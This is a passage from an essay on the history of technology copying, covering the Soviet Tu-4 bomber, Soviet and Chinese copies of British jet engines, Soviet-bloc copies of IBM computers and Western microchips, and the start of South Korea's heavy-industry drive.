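The remote gun system looked much harder to copy. A pressurised hull could not have large openings for guns, so the B-29's gunners sat at clear blisters with sights. Analog computers made by General Electric aimed the guns, which were in turrets elsewhere on the aircraft, and a gunner could control any turret he was in a position to aim. The circuits used many switches and small parts that Soviet industry had never made. A team under I. I. Toropov reproduced the system, which surprised even Tupolev, and then adapted it to Soviet 23-millimetre cannon. However, Steeljaw Scribe's *Red Bulls*, a blog post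 on the programme, reports that the system was especially troublesome in use.

The B-29 needed larger tyres than any Soviet plant could make, so the government sent agents to buy them in the West as war surplus. Ingenium reports that in 1946 the government also tried to buy wheels and brake assemblies. A tyre is far simpler than a gun computer and easy to draw. The difficulty presumably lay in the rubber and in the equipment for moulding it at that size, neither of which engineers could get by measuring a finished tyre.

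### An engine with a longer history

Tupolev's biggest departure from the original was the engine. For the Tu-4, he used the ASh-73TK, designed by Arkady Shvetsov, instead of asking him to copy the B-29's Wright R-3350. Soviet factories had been making a smaller Wright engine, the nine-cylinder R-1820, under licence since the 1930s, and Shvetsov had spent years developing 18-cylinder engines from it. His M-70 failed in 1938 with cracked connecting rods and burnt valves. The M-71 passed its official tests in 1942, but no factory had room to build it. The ASh-73TK, developed from the M-71, finished testing at the end of 1946.

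The bomber that took 23 months therefore flew on an engine that had taken eight years to develop. Shvetsov did take some parts from the B-29. *Tu-4 BULL*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the magneto, the heat-resistant bearings and the turbocharger, which uses exhaust gas to force air into the engine at altitude. These are among the parts that most limit an engine's performance. Even so, the Tu-4 is weak evidence of how fast Soviet engineers with no relevant experience could have copied a large engine.

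### Fires, runaway propellers and jammed wheels

The early Tu-4 was dangerous. Its engines overheated and caught fire, and its propellers "ran away", spinning faster than their controls could limit. The de-icing system failed and the landing gear jammed. One pilot, Rafael Kapreylan, landed on a single main wheel when the gear would not fully extend. Another, A. G. Vasil'chenko, ordered his crew to jump from a burning aircraft. Nine of the eleven had jumped when the fire went out, and he was able to land.

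Much of this had happened to the Americans too. The B-29 had engine fires and propeller trouble, and crews sometimes flew with spare engines. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, puts the service life of the early R-3350 engine at 15 hours. Vladimir Rigmant, the director of the Tupolev Museum, said in 2001 that "our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones".

CBS News describes these as flaws the Soviets copied, but that is doubtful for the engine fires, because Shvetsov's engine was a different design. Both engines had 18 cylinders in two rings, one behind the other, so the rear ring received air that the front one had already heated. Any designer of such an engine had to learn how to keep it cool. Shvetsov's bureau strengthened the crankshaft and pistons and changed the exhaust valves over successive production batches, and the overheating eventually stopped. The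 landing-gear failures look more like a Soviet problem, since Tupolev had already had great difficulty with the mechanism that raised and lowered the wheels.

American crews had also learned things that the Soviets could not discover by measuring an aircraft. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Americans only worked out in 1945 how to cruise near the bomber's ceiling on the way to a target, which saved enough fuel for it to reach its intended range. The Soviets found some of Boeing's manuals aboard the interned aircraft, but those had landed in 1944, before American crews had worked this out. Soviet crews had to find out for themselves how best to fly the bomber. Flight tests went on until 1949, two years after the first flight, and Ingenium notes how hard the air and ground crews worked to master the aircraft.

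### Learning without Boeing

Soviet industry built working copies of the B-29's airframe and gun computer without instruction from Boeing or General Electric. For these products, then, the strong form of the tacit-knowledge claim, that know-how can't be transferred without personal teaching, is false. The gun computer is the stronger evidence because Soviet industry had made nothing like it before. The engine is weak evidence because it was descended from one built under an American licence, and American firms that sell a licence usually help the buyer use it.

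The Soviets had useful experience in other respects. By 1940 they had the largest fleet of four-engined bombers in the world, though most of it was out of date. Tupolev's deputy, Dmitry Markov, had worked on adapting an American Vultee aircraft. One air regiment flew nineteen B-25s, twelve B-17s and a B-24, so its pilots and mechanics knew American equipment well. The Tu-4's radio was a type the Soviets had received in Lend-Lease B-25s. Soviet intelligence had collected manuals and stolen technical papers on the B-29 before any of the bombers landed in Soviet territory. A state with three intact B-29s but none of this background might have needed much longer to copy them, or might have failed.

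The programme also had Stalin's full attention, so Tupolev could call on any factory in the country. Priority could not supply missing knowledge, but it allowed the state to pay for many attempts at once and shortened the waits between them. The copy's speed is therefore a good guide to what an experienced industry could do when the state spared no expense, but a weaker guide to how quickly a commercial firm could copy a product while watching its costs.

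Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have since become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. They contrast Imperial Germany, which matched Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship, with China's struggle to build fighters as good as America's. If they are right, the Tu-4 shows what was possible with 1940s technology, and a stealth fighter would take longer to copy. But complexity slows copying even when every detail is written down, so a longer delay would not by itself show that tacit knowledge was the barrier.

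Copying the B-29 left Soviet industry better able to design its own aircraft, much as Soviet training did for the steelworks at Baotou. Hardesty credits the Tu-4 with introducing new materials and manufacturing methods across the industry. The Kazan factory built its last Tu-4 in 1952 and the next year began producing the Tu-16, a jet bomber that Tupolev's bureau had designed itself.

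## Copying jet engines in the Soviet Union and China

Jet engines are a better test than the Tu-4 of how fast a country can copy an engine, because the Tu-4's engine already had eight years of Soviet development behind it. In 1947 the Soviet Union began copying two British turbojets, and two years later its factories were making hundreds of them. China signed a licence for a British jet engine in 1975 but did not build it wholly from Chinese parts until 2009.

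### Heat, creep and the turbine blade

A turbojet has a compressor at the front that packs air into combustion chambers, where burning kerosene heats it. The hot gas then spins a turbine, a bladed wheel that drives the compressor through a shaft. The remaining energy pushes the gas out of the nozzle at the back faster than the air came in, propelling the aircraft forward.

A turbofan adds a large fan at the front, which a turbine also drives. The fan sends some air through the hot core and the rest around it, and the bypass ratio is the amount that goes around the core divided by the amount that goes through it. Airliners use high-bypass engines, which burn less fuel. Fighters use low-bypass engines, which work better at high speed and usually have an afterburner that burns extra fuel behind the turbine.

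Hotter gas gives more thrust from an engine of the same size, so designers raise the temperature until the turbine blades can barely stand it. In the Derwent V, one of the two British engines, the gas reached the turbine at 849°C. The blades must also hold together while they spin. The outward acceleration at a distance r from the shaft is

a = ω²r

where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. The Soviet copy of the Derwent turned at 14,700 revolutions a minute, which makes ω about 1,540. At 25 centimetres from the shaft, that gives 60,000 times the acceleration of gravity, so each gram of metal pulls outward like a 60-kilogram weight.

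Hot metal under a steady load slowly stretches, or creeps, even when the load is too small to deform it permanently at first. A blade that stretches too far wrecks the turbine, so each type of engine has an official life in hours, after which mechanics must overhaul it.

Metallurgists first tackled creep with better alloys. Nimonic 80, which a British team developed for Frank Whittle's early jet engines, is mainly nickel, with about 20 percent chromium and a little titanium and aluminium. Designers later cooled the blades by blowing air through narrow passages inside them. According to VIAM, Russia's institute for aviation materials, casting in a mould formed around a wax model is practically the only way to make a blade with such a complicated cavity. Soviet cast blades of the 1960s could run 200°C hotter than blades of the best forged alloy.

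The best modern turbine blades are single crystals. Ordinary metal consists of many small grains, and much of the creep at high temperature happens along the boundaries between them. A single crystal has no boundaries. To grow one, the foundry must solidify the metal slowly from one end, and one stray grain can spoil the blade. A rival who gets a finished blade can find out what it contains and measure its passages, but learns much less about the furnace settings that produced it.

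### Fifty-five engines from Rolls-Royce

In 1946 Soviet factories were making two types of turbojet, both copies of German designs with about 0.8 tonnes of thrust. Rolls-Royce's Nene gave 2.3 tonnes. The Soviet government asked to buy the Nene and the smaller Derwent V, along with the right to manufacture them. The British government refused the manufacturing rights but let Rolls-Royce sell 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents.

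The engine designer Vladimir Klimov went to England to choose the engines. In a popular story, he dropped handkerchiefs on the factory floor to collect metal shavings. Sukhanovsky (2012) dismisses this as workshop folklore in *Klimov*, a flattering biography approved by the designer's old company. The British did show their guests workshops and drawings, but Sukhanovsky doubts that anyone could learn such complicated techniques at a glance. Soviet intelligence also obtained documents on the engines, according to Polot's *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (2020), an article on a Polish aviation website.

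British politicians later argued, in effect, over whether tacit knowledge was a barrier to copying the engine. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1953), the Labour MP George Wigg said engineers had assured him that the real secret was the "know-how", which the Russians could not get "even if they got the engine". A junior minister, A. R. W. Low, replied that Britain had been about five years ahead in 1946 but only three years or less by 1949, because the Russians had made an almost exact copy. Both men had party reasons for their views, since a Labour government had approved the sale.

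The copy worked, as Low said. Klimov's team produced a full set of drawings in two months in early 1947 and used up six Nene engines on measurement, materials analysis and endurance runs. Most of the designers knew only piston engines, so a professor taught them thermodynamics and compressor theory. When they suggested improvements, Klimov told them to copy the engine exactly and make changes only once they had some experience.

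Soviet engineers simplified the fuel system in the RD-500, their copy of the Derwent, and the fuel then burned unevenly and cracked the combustion chambers. Klimov's copy of the Nene, the RD-45, was so close to the original that he joked that only the nameplate was different.

| Event | Date | Months after the first delivery |
|---|---|---|
| First British engines delivered | December 1946 to March 1947 | 0 |
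| The RD-500 first runs | 31 December 1947 | 9–12 |
| The RD-500 passes a 100-hour state test | September 1948 | 18–21 |
| The government orders the VK-1, a larger Nene copy, into production | May 1949 | 26–29 |
| MiG-15s in squadrons, Nene copies in quantity production | By October 1949 | 31–34 |

The ranges reflect a disagreement about when the engines were delivered. Low dated the first delivery to December 1946, but according to Polot the first ten Derwents left England on 21 March 1947. In Hansard (1948), the minister responsible said all 55 engines were delivered in 1947. Klimov's drawings suggest that at least a few Nenes arrived early.

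The MiG-15 fighter first flew on 30 December 1947, and popular histories often use that date to show how fast Soviet engineers copied British engines. Polot says the aircraft had a Soviet engine, but Sukhanovsky says it had a British Nene. If Sukhanovsky is right, the flight shows how quickly Soviet designers could build an airframe around a British engine.

### The blades that stretched

The turbine alloy gave the most trouble. Stepan Mikoyan, a test pilot whose uncle designed the MiG-15, trained at a factory that made the RD-45. Staff there told him that English factories kept secret the workshops that made the alloy and machined the blades, while Soviet factories guarded the assembly hall.

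KhN 80T, the Soviet substitute for the alloy Nimonic 80, crept much faster than Nimonic 80 did. Polot reports that inspectors rejected more than 30 percent of the RD-500's blade castings, and that blades which passed still lengthened in use and damaged the turbine. The engine's official life between overhauls was 100 hours, compared with 125 for the Derwent, and it rarely reached 100. Polot also reports that it produced less thrust than the Derwent, but that comparison is doubtful because Sukhanovsky lists the Derwents that Britain sold at 1,590 kilograms of thrust, the same as the Soviet copy.

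The first RD-500s took 20,000 hours of labour each, but by March 1949 each took 4,700. One Moscow factory built 97 in 1948 and 462 in 1949, and another in Kazan added about 300. The VK-1, which passed more air than the Nene and gave 2.7 tonnes of thrust, entered production in 1949 with a life of 100 hours, which rose to 250 by 1952.

So documents, examples and a brief factory visit were enough for a working engine within about a year and for volume production in two to three. Wigg's engineers were wrong to think that a lack of know-how would stop the Russians, though they would have been right to expect it to shorten the engines' life. Copying was no faster than designing a new engine, however. The Australian War Memorial's *Rolls Royce Nene Jet Engine* records that Rolls-Royce designed and built the prototype Nene in six months of 1944, while the Soviet Union needed more than ten months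 to get from the decision to copy the Derwent to a running engine. Rolls-Royce had already built two jet engines, and that experience saved it more time than having a finished engine to copy saved the Soviet Union.

Copying the Nene also did not bring the Soviet Union level with the most advanced engine makers. By May 1953, British manufacturers were already giving up centrifugal engines like the Nene, which fling air outward to compress it (The Spectator, 1953). Newer engines compress air by passing it through rows of small blades along the shaft. These axial compressors are harder to design because all the rows have to work well together.

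### China's licence for the Spey

China learned to build jet engines in the 1950s by making Soviet models, including the VK-1, which it called the WP-5. Designing its own took much longer. In 2002, after 20 years of development, the makers of the WP-14 turbojet presented it as the first jet engine wholly designed, built and tested in China. Even then it was behind the best foreign engines, according to The China Project's *China’s real but gradual progress in developing its own jet engines* (2022). A more powerful turbofan, the WS-6, never entered service.

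In 1975 Rolls-Royce agreed to let China manufacture its Spey turbofan, an engine designed in the 1960s. According to MiGFlug's *Xian JH-7 Flying Leopard*, Chinese workers assembled the first batch from British parts, but China did not reliably produce a fully Chinese version, the WS-9, until the mid-2000s. A Chinese army newspaper, quoted in China Defense Blog's *JH-7A's WS-9 Qinling engine* (2010), said the engine became 100 percent Chinese in the spring of 2009, 34 years after the licence.

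At some point China also tried to copy the Spey without help and failed. *The Chinese aircraft engine industry*, a column reposted on a Russian forum, places this attempt before the licence. StrategyPage's *China Builds A Legal Rolls Royce That Works* (2010) describes it as piracy that ended when China came to terms with Rolls-Royce. It adds that Rolls-Royce had quietly continued to supply some engines and technical help despite the Western arms embargo of 1989. On either account, China had a licence, British parts and some British advice, and still took more than ten times as long as the Soviet Union took without a licence.

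### The WS-10, WS-15 and CJ-1000A

Most accounts date the WS-10, China's first high-thrust fighter turbofan, to the late 1980s and its successor, the WS-15, to the 1990s. The CJ-1000A is a civil engine for the C919 airliner, which still uses imported engines.

| Engine | Work began | First reported flight | Reported thrust (tonnes) | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WS-9 | 1975 licence | Not comparable (existing engine) | 9.3 | In service |
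| WS-10 | Late 1980s | 2001–02, on an Su-27 | 14–15 in recent versions | In wide service |
| WS-15 | 1990s | January 2022, on a J-20 | 18–19 claimed | On newly built J-20s |
| CJ-1000A | 2007 | Not officially confirmed | 13.5 (target) | Awaiting certification |

This account of the WS-10's early history comes mostly from a Jane's article reposted on a forum as *Old Jane's Article About WS-10*. The programme "stumbled along" from 1992 to 1997 for lack of money, and a test accident then delayed it again. In July 2004 a faulty bearing caused an engine to fail in flight, though the aircraft returned on its other engine. In May 2005 officials declared the WS-10 close to the prototype stage, and endurance testing followed. By 2021 it was powering China's J-20 stealth fighter, which had originally used Russian engines.

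Independent observers can confirm that the WS-15 has reached production aircraft, but they can confirm little about how well it works. A production J-20 first flew with two WS-15s on 27 December 2025, according to *Китай направи пробив*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud that relays a report by Military Watch Magazine. In January 2026, VPK.name's *Полноценное пятое поколение* reported that the manufacturer had since published photographs of a newly built J-20 with the engine's distinctive nozzles.

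The thrust figures are much less certain. The China Project gave 15 to 18 tonnes in 2022, VPK.name gave more than 18 in early 2026, and VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* gave about 19 later that year. None comes from an independent measurement. The reports also give no service life in hours, which would be a better guide to blade quality than thrust.

Chinese claims about the industry as a whole also deserve caution. In 2022 the editor of a Chinese aviation magazine said that the gap with the United States had shrunk from 20–30 years to 10–15. The China Project cited an estimate that, in the same year, at least 40 percent of the engines in Chinese fighters were still Russian or relied on Russian parts. In July 2024 the defence publisher Janes still saw a significant gap between Chinese and Western makers and thought reliability was the main problem.

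The CJ-1000A has moved more slowly. In 2022 observers thought it might power the C919 in 2025 at the earliest. In February 2026, *China must solve its jet engine puzzle to challenge Airbus, Boeing* (Liu 2026) cited an independent analyst, Li Hanming, who expected 2030 at the earliest. In late 2026, HK01's *C919國產引擎據報適航取證收尾 長江-1000A油耗較進口降7%* reported that industry sources hoped for a certificate in 2027 or 2028. The 7 percent fuel saving over the imported engine, claimed in the headline, is a target.

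The maker has completed most of the certification tests, but largely on the ground or in chambers that simulate high altitude. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc sắp đưa động cơ phản lực nội địa lên C919* notes that photographs appear to show the engine on a Y-20 military transport, and that the maker has never confirmed such flights. But Li has said the Y-20 tests took place and went better than expected.

### Why two years became decades

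Tighter tolerances explain the least about why copying was slow. In 1947, converting British inches to millimetres meant that Klimov's team had to choose new clearances for every joint. This was difficult because parts that fitted too loosely reduced the engine's performance, and parts that fitted too tightly made it fail. But the team solved the problem within months, using what they knew from piston engines. Tolerances can also be written on drawings. China's licence for the Spey would normally have included such drawings, yet production was still slow. Keeping thousands of parts within tolerance is harder, but that depends on the manufacturing process.

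Missing process knowledge is a better explanation, and turbine blades are the clearest case. They were the Soviet Union's worst problem in 1947. Nearly eighty years later, according to Trud, one of the last obstacles for China's WS-15 was mass-producing single-crystal blades and turbine discs of good enough quality. Janes also links the reliability of Chinese engines to alloys, bearings, blades and manufacturing methods. Modern blades require more process knowledge than the Nene's solid ones, which fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that growing complexity has slowed imitation.

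Rolls-Royce kept its alloy workshop secret, so some of what Soviet and Chinese engineers lacked was probably a recipe of temperatures and times rather than tacit knowledge. The China Project quotes a foreign observer who called engine-making "more art than science", but the observer may have been describing secrecy as much as skill.

Interrupted funding also mattered a great deal. *The Chinese aircraft engine industry* describes several competing engine companies, none large enough to keep pace with foreign ones. According to The China Project, large investment began only in 2016, when the state set up the Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC). Unlike the Soviet Union in 1947, China also had a foreign supplier. Russia supplied about 4,000 engines for military aircraft and helicopters between 1992 and 2019, roughly 150 a year, so the Chinese air force could keep flying while the domestic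 engines were late.

Progress quickened after 2016, as would be expected if money had been the main obstacle. The WS-10 was in the J-20 within five years and the WS-15 in production aircraft within ten. But both programmes were already decades old in 2016, and the new money may mostly have helped engineers apply what earlier teams had learned. The CJ-1000A fits the funding explanation less well, because it will have had at least 14 years of generous support if it enters service in 2030. Zhang Yanzhong, a senior figure in China's aviation programme, told viewers of state television to be patient because engines take about 20 years to develop and mature.

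The fourth explanation is the number of hours of running needed to show that an engine is reliable. The RD-500's 100-hour test took about four days of continuous running. A civil engine has to meet a much harder standard. Suppose that engineers want to be 95 percent sure that an engine will fail in flight less than once in 100,000 hours, and that failures happen at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

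T ≈ 3/λ

or about 300,000 hours without a single failure. Ten engines running day and night would need more than three years. Manufacturers do not test for that long before they sell an engine, so airlines and air forces supply much of the evidence in service, and a new entrant starts with none.

Military experience only partly fills this gap. In Dân trí's *Lo rủi ro từ nước ngoài, Trung Quốc tăng tốc chế tạo*, Li points out that air forces use their engines less, service them more often and accept more risk of failure. Airlines want engines that burn little fuel, seldom need maintenance and almost never fail.

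Formal testing accounts for a small part of the delay. Li allows up to two years for the CJ-1000A's certification and up to two more for testing it on the C919, at most four of the 23 years between 2007 and 2030. Testing's larger effect is to slow learning. A foundry that changes how it casts a blade may not know whether the change worked until the blade has run for hundreds of hours, and if the blade creeps, the foundry has to start again. With steady funding it can test several versions at once, as Klimov liked to do with troublesome parts, but China's engine makers lacked steady funding for most of the WS-10's history.

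## Soviet-bloc copies of Western computers and microchips

The Nene was still a good engine when Soviet factories began mass-producing copies of it. Computers and microchips changed faster, so a copy was often out of date before it worked properly. From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies spent two decades copying American machines, using thousands of stolen documents and smuggled tools, but never caught up.

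### Why the Soviet bloc copied IBM

The Soviet Union had good computer designers of its own. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow finished designing the BESM-6 in 1965, and production began in 1968. The machine performed about a million operations a second, but the factory built only 355 in 19 years.

IBM had meanwhile brought out the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs, and Soviet planners wanted a similar family. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum records that Lebedev's institute led the first work on one in 1966 and cited IBM's series as a good example. Some prominent computer scientists wanted a Soviet design, but the planners chose IBM's. The new machines were called the ES series, or "Unified System", and also Ryad. Goodman and Davis (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, called the series "effectively a reverse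 engineering" of System/360.

Copying IBM's computers as the Ryad series took five years or about eight, depending on whether one counts from the project's announcement or from the first reported leak of the plan. CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) dates the announcement to 1967 and the first production to 1972. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet official had leaked the plan in about 1964. According to CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987), the copying took longer than IBM's original development.

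The planners chose IBM's design because it was proven and because a compatible machine could in principle immediately run the huge stock of programs that IBM and its customers had written. Many of these programs were freely available. Speed mattered less to the planners. The ES-1060, a large model first delivered in 1978, performed about a million operations a second, roughly as many as the BESM-6 had ten years earlier, though such counts are only a crude way to compare different designs.

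Soviet-bloc engineers struggled to make their computers compatible with IBM's. Most IBM models carried out each instruction as a series of smaller stored steps, called microcode. IBM had written its microcode for its own circuits, and Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so Soviet engineers had to write new microcode. The East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The CIA blamed hardware differences, inexperience in testing large systems, and the low morale of young programmers who had to translate other people's code. A program is almost entirely codified knowledge, so these delays had little to do with tacit knowledge.

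Published knowledge sometimes misled the engineers who copied Western computers. The ES-1050 used circuit boards with 12 layers, probably because Western journals had praised multilayer boards. American designers had since become less enthusiastic about them, because each added layer meant more faulty boards, and they typically used no more than four layers. The CIA thought the Soviet designers might not have known about this change.

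### How far behind the copies were

Most of the lags below come from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), which compared the dates when equivalent products first appeared. I added the East German chips.

| Western product | Western date | Copy | Lag (years) | Output, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1965 | First ES series, from 1972 | 7–8 | Over 15,000 ES machines of all generations by 1998 |
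| IBM System/370 | 1970–71 | Second ES series, 1977–79 | 7–8 | Included above |
| DEC PDP-11/40 minicomputer | About 1973 | SM-4, about 1978 | 5 | 1,000 SM machines a year hoped for by 1982 |
| Intel 8080 processor | 1974 | K580, 1978 | 4 | Not known |
| AMD 2901 processor | 1975 | K1804, 1981 | 6 | Not known |
| Zilog Z80 processor | 1976 | U880, 1980 (East Germany) | 4 | Not known |
| Intel 8086 processor | 1978 | K1810, 1983 | 5–6 | Not known |
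| Intel 80286 processor | 1982 | U80601, 1989 (East Germany) | 7 | Made for about a year |
| Toshiba one-megabit memory | 1986 | U61000, 1988 (East Germany) | 2 | Small quantities |

Some copies were very close. The U880 reproduced almost all of the Z80's bugs and undocumented instructions, much as Tupolev's team had reproduced a repair patch on the B-29.

Measuring the lag by first deliveries understates it. The CIA thought that taking quantity, quality and price into account would add about four years to the lag in mainframes and several years to the lags in minicomputers and memory chips. In 1979, Soviet officials admitted to problems with "yield and reliability" on the production line for SM minicomputers. Almost 100,000 of DEC's PDP-11 minicomputers were in use by the end of 1981.

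The shortest lag in the table is also the most misleading, because East Germany made a working one-megabit memory chip quickly but never reached volume production. Its leaders ordered the chip in 1986, and engineers presented one to Erich Honecker, the head of state, on 12 September 1988. According to Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, staff had swapped the original chip for a similar one just before the ceremony. The DDR Museum says that the Dresden research centre made only small quantities, that each chip would have cost about 100 times as much as its Western counterpart, and that Toshiba had already been mass-producing its version for two years.

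It is also unclear how much of the chip was a copy. Enno Park, writing in the German weekly Jungle World, dismisses as a rumour the claim that it reproduced a Japanese design. He says the East Germans planned to follow the example of Siemens, which had licensed Toshiba's design, but got the documents from their intelligence service. They also depended on Western equipment and ceramic casings, which reached them through countries such as India.

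### What engineers can learn from a finished chip

A chip factory builds a circuit in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, workers project a pattern through a mask, then etch the surface, add material, or bake in tiny amounts of an impurity to change how the silicon conducts.

A copyist can recover most of a chip's design from the chip itself. Engineers open the casing, photograph the top layer, dissolve it, photograph the next, and trace the circuit from the pictures. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team needed one to four years to reverse-engineer a microprocessor. The photographs do not show furnace temperatures and times, the purity of the chemicals, the cleanliness of the room or the machine settings. Engineers can infer some of these from tests on the chip, but they have to find most of them by experiment.

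Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, handed his engineers an American SN-51 chip and gave them three months to copy it "one-for-one", according to a passage from Chris Miller's book *Chip War* quoted by The CPU Shack (2025).

The chips for the first ES computers show the difference between copying a circuit and copying the process for making it. Soviet engineers copied a family of Texas Instruments circuits so closely that the published diagrams were identical. Production problems followed, and later versions had an extra transistor. Transistors in these circuits were slow to switch off if driven too hard. American factories eventually solved this by adding gold to particular parts of the chip, which required precise control of masking and baking. The CIA thought the Soviet factories may have added the transistor because they lacked that control, and estimated that their process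 was five to seven years behind.

Poor control also reduces yield, the share of chips that work. If fatal defects fall at random, a simple formula gives

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The East German memory chip measured 12.60 by 4.53 millimetres, or about 0.57 square centimetres. With one defect per square centimetre, 57 percent of such chips would work. With five, 6 percent would, and with ten, about one in 300. (I chose these defect rates for illustration. The real ones are not known.)

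The formula helps explain why many Soviet microprocessors were "bit-slice" designs, which split one processor among several chips, a practice that puzzled American analysts. At five defects per square centimetre, a chip a quarter the size of the East German one would have a yield of 49 percent. Western firms avoided bit-slice designs with the most common type of transistor because they were inefficient, but a factory with a dirty process had good reason to use them.

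High volume helps to raise yield, because engineers can learn from each batch which step is spoiling the most chips. Firms outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Low yield kept Soviet output down, which in turn slowed the learning needed to improve yield.

### What espionage and smuggling supplied

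The main Soviet chip centre was Zelenograd, a closed city near Moscow that, according to another CIA paper, was equipped "literally from scratch" with Western technology. The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) counts more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment that the Soviets obtained between the early 1970s and early 1980s. In one year they smuggled 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces, 10 machines for lining up masks and three testers. They also bought hundreds of tons of pure silicon, legally until 1980 and then through middlemen.

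According to the same account, copying a single American memory tester saved several hundred person-years of development. The KGB was also assigned to obtain technical documents on the IBM 370. The Pentagon concluded that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Western technology benefited about 5,000 Soviet projects each year, eliminating or shortening research stages in 27 percent of them and raising the technical level of 66 percent.

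The Pentagon wanted tighter export controls, so it had a reason to overstate the gains. Six months earlier, the CIA had also put the lag in microprocessors at four to six years but expected it to grow. Asia Times (2022) puts the overall lag at seven to ten years by the late 1980s. These estimates suggest that smuggling narrowed the gap for a time, though they may not measure the same thing.

### Why the lag did not close

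The Soviet record on chips broadly fits the view that tacit process knowledge was the main barrier, because working samples came fairly quickly while yields stayed poor even in factories with good machines. The CIA cited an estimate that Soviet chip factories would have produced more than ten times as much with American processes and equipment. If tacit knowledge was the barrier, losing skilled people should also have hurt, and Asia Times says that anti-Jewish purges removed much of Zelenograd's creative staff. But the Soviet Union was also five to ten years behind in large software systems, which don't depend on manufacturing skill, so tacit manufacturing skill cannot explain the whole lag.

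Export controls are another possible explanation for the Soviet lag. The United States and its allies coordinated them through COCOM, a committee that decided which goods members should not sell to communist countries. If controls were decisive, the Soviets should have done well wherever they got the equipment. The Pentagon's estimate of a shrinking gap supports this, but the plant at Yerevan, in Armenia, counts against it. A Japanese firm built the plant to make plated-wire memory, an older technology that stores data on magnetically coated wires, and supplied extensive documentation. The firm handed it over in December 1976, the year it stopped making such memory itself. The plant's rated capacity was 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5 percent of capacity for that period. The CIA blamed poor Soviet metals, a problem unrelated to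 export controls and not obviously one of tacit knowledge. Controls probably did more harm by keeping foreign engineers away from smuggled machines than by blocking equipment. Without those engineers, Zelenograd was in much the same position as the Chinese steel plants that got equipment without training.

Planning incentives should have produced large quantities of old products, long delays for new ones, and poor cooperation between organisations, and the evidence fits this well. Managers earned rewards for meeting output targets, so changing a product was risky. Design institutes were separate from factories and sometimes produced designs that the factories could not make. Thirty ministries were involved in personal computers. Yet the same system had quickly copied the Nene jet engine and the B-29 bomber. Those projects had fixed goals and Stalin's backing, whereas chips needed constant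 small improvements from thousands of suppliers and users. The CIA described Soviet progress as spurts towards a set target, followed by stagnation.

The CIA expected ordinary Soviet users to face shortages of computers, so many people wanted them, but they had no way to pay for better ones. Without paying civilian customers, factories would have too few orders to learn from. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* notes that Zelenograd sold mainly to the Soviet military and had only the communist bloc as a market. According to Time, the Soviet State Bank had no modern computerised system for processing cheques in the 1970s. Soviet chips were also hard to sell abroad because their pins were 2.5 millimetres apart instead of the Western 2.54, a difference that adds up to 0.76 millimetres over a row of 20 pins.

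The end of Soviet planning and military orders gives a rough test of both explanations. Freethink says Zelenograd's factories shut after the Soviet military dissolved in 1992. But the Los Angeles Times article *Capitalist Spirit Sweeps Russia's Silicon Valley* reported that one of them, Mikron, was making 250 million chips a year in 1996 and exporting 80 percent of them. Its engineers evidently knew how to make at least some kinds of chips that foreigners would buy.

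Copying itself may have kept the Soviet bloc behind. Engineers could not start copying a product until it was on sale, and by the time the copy was ready, the leader had moved on. The CIA estimated that Soviet engineers needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and reach pilot production, so a policy of copying guaranteed a lag of more than three years, however well they did it. In *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (1985), a note archived on SAILDART, the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that copying each new version exactly saved the Soviets enormous time and cost, but that their need to keep doing it gave the West new ways to control the transfer of technology.

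If copying was the main cause of the lag, the lag should have stayed roughly constant, and Soviet designers working on their own should have done better. Both generations of ES mainframe did lag by seven to eight years. Processors mostly lagged by four to seven years, so the three-year minimum accounts for about half of a typical processor lag.

Soviet designers who did not copy IBM did not do clearly better. The M-10, a Soviet design described in 1979, averaged over five million operations a second, five times the speed of the ES-1060. But the Elbrus-1, the most ambitious Soviet computer of the period, resembled in its architecture an American Burroughs machine first delivered in 1970. In 1985 the Soviet Union still had no match for the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976. Small production runs do not explain that gap, since the Soviets built five to ten Elbrus machines a year and Cray delivered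 about seven machines. Soviet designers still depended on Soviet chips and disks, so abandoning the IBM copies would have removed only one source of delay.

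## Steel and shipbuilding in South Korea

South Korean steel and shipbuilding firms had more foreign teachers than Soviet computer factories did. They also had cheap government loans and foreign customers, whom the Soviet factories had no need to win. When the country's steel company was founded in 1968, none of its staff had seen an integrated steelworks, which makes iron from ore, turns it into steel and rolls the steel on one site. By the mid-1980s the company was building its second integrated steelworks almost unaided.

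### The Heavy and Chemical Industry drive

President Park Chung-hee's government announced the Heavy and Chemical Industry drive in January 1973, targeting steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) traces the timing to a military threat. In 1969 Richard Nixon had said that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support, and South Korea feared that American troops would leave. It had no arms industry, and its first attempts to make weapons had suffered from poor materials. Officials therefore began with the materials, which they could also export, and took much of their plan from Japan.

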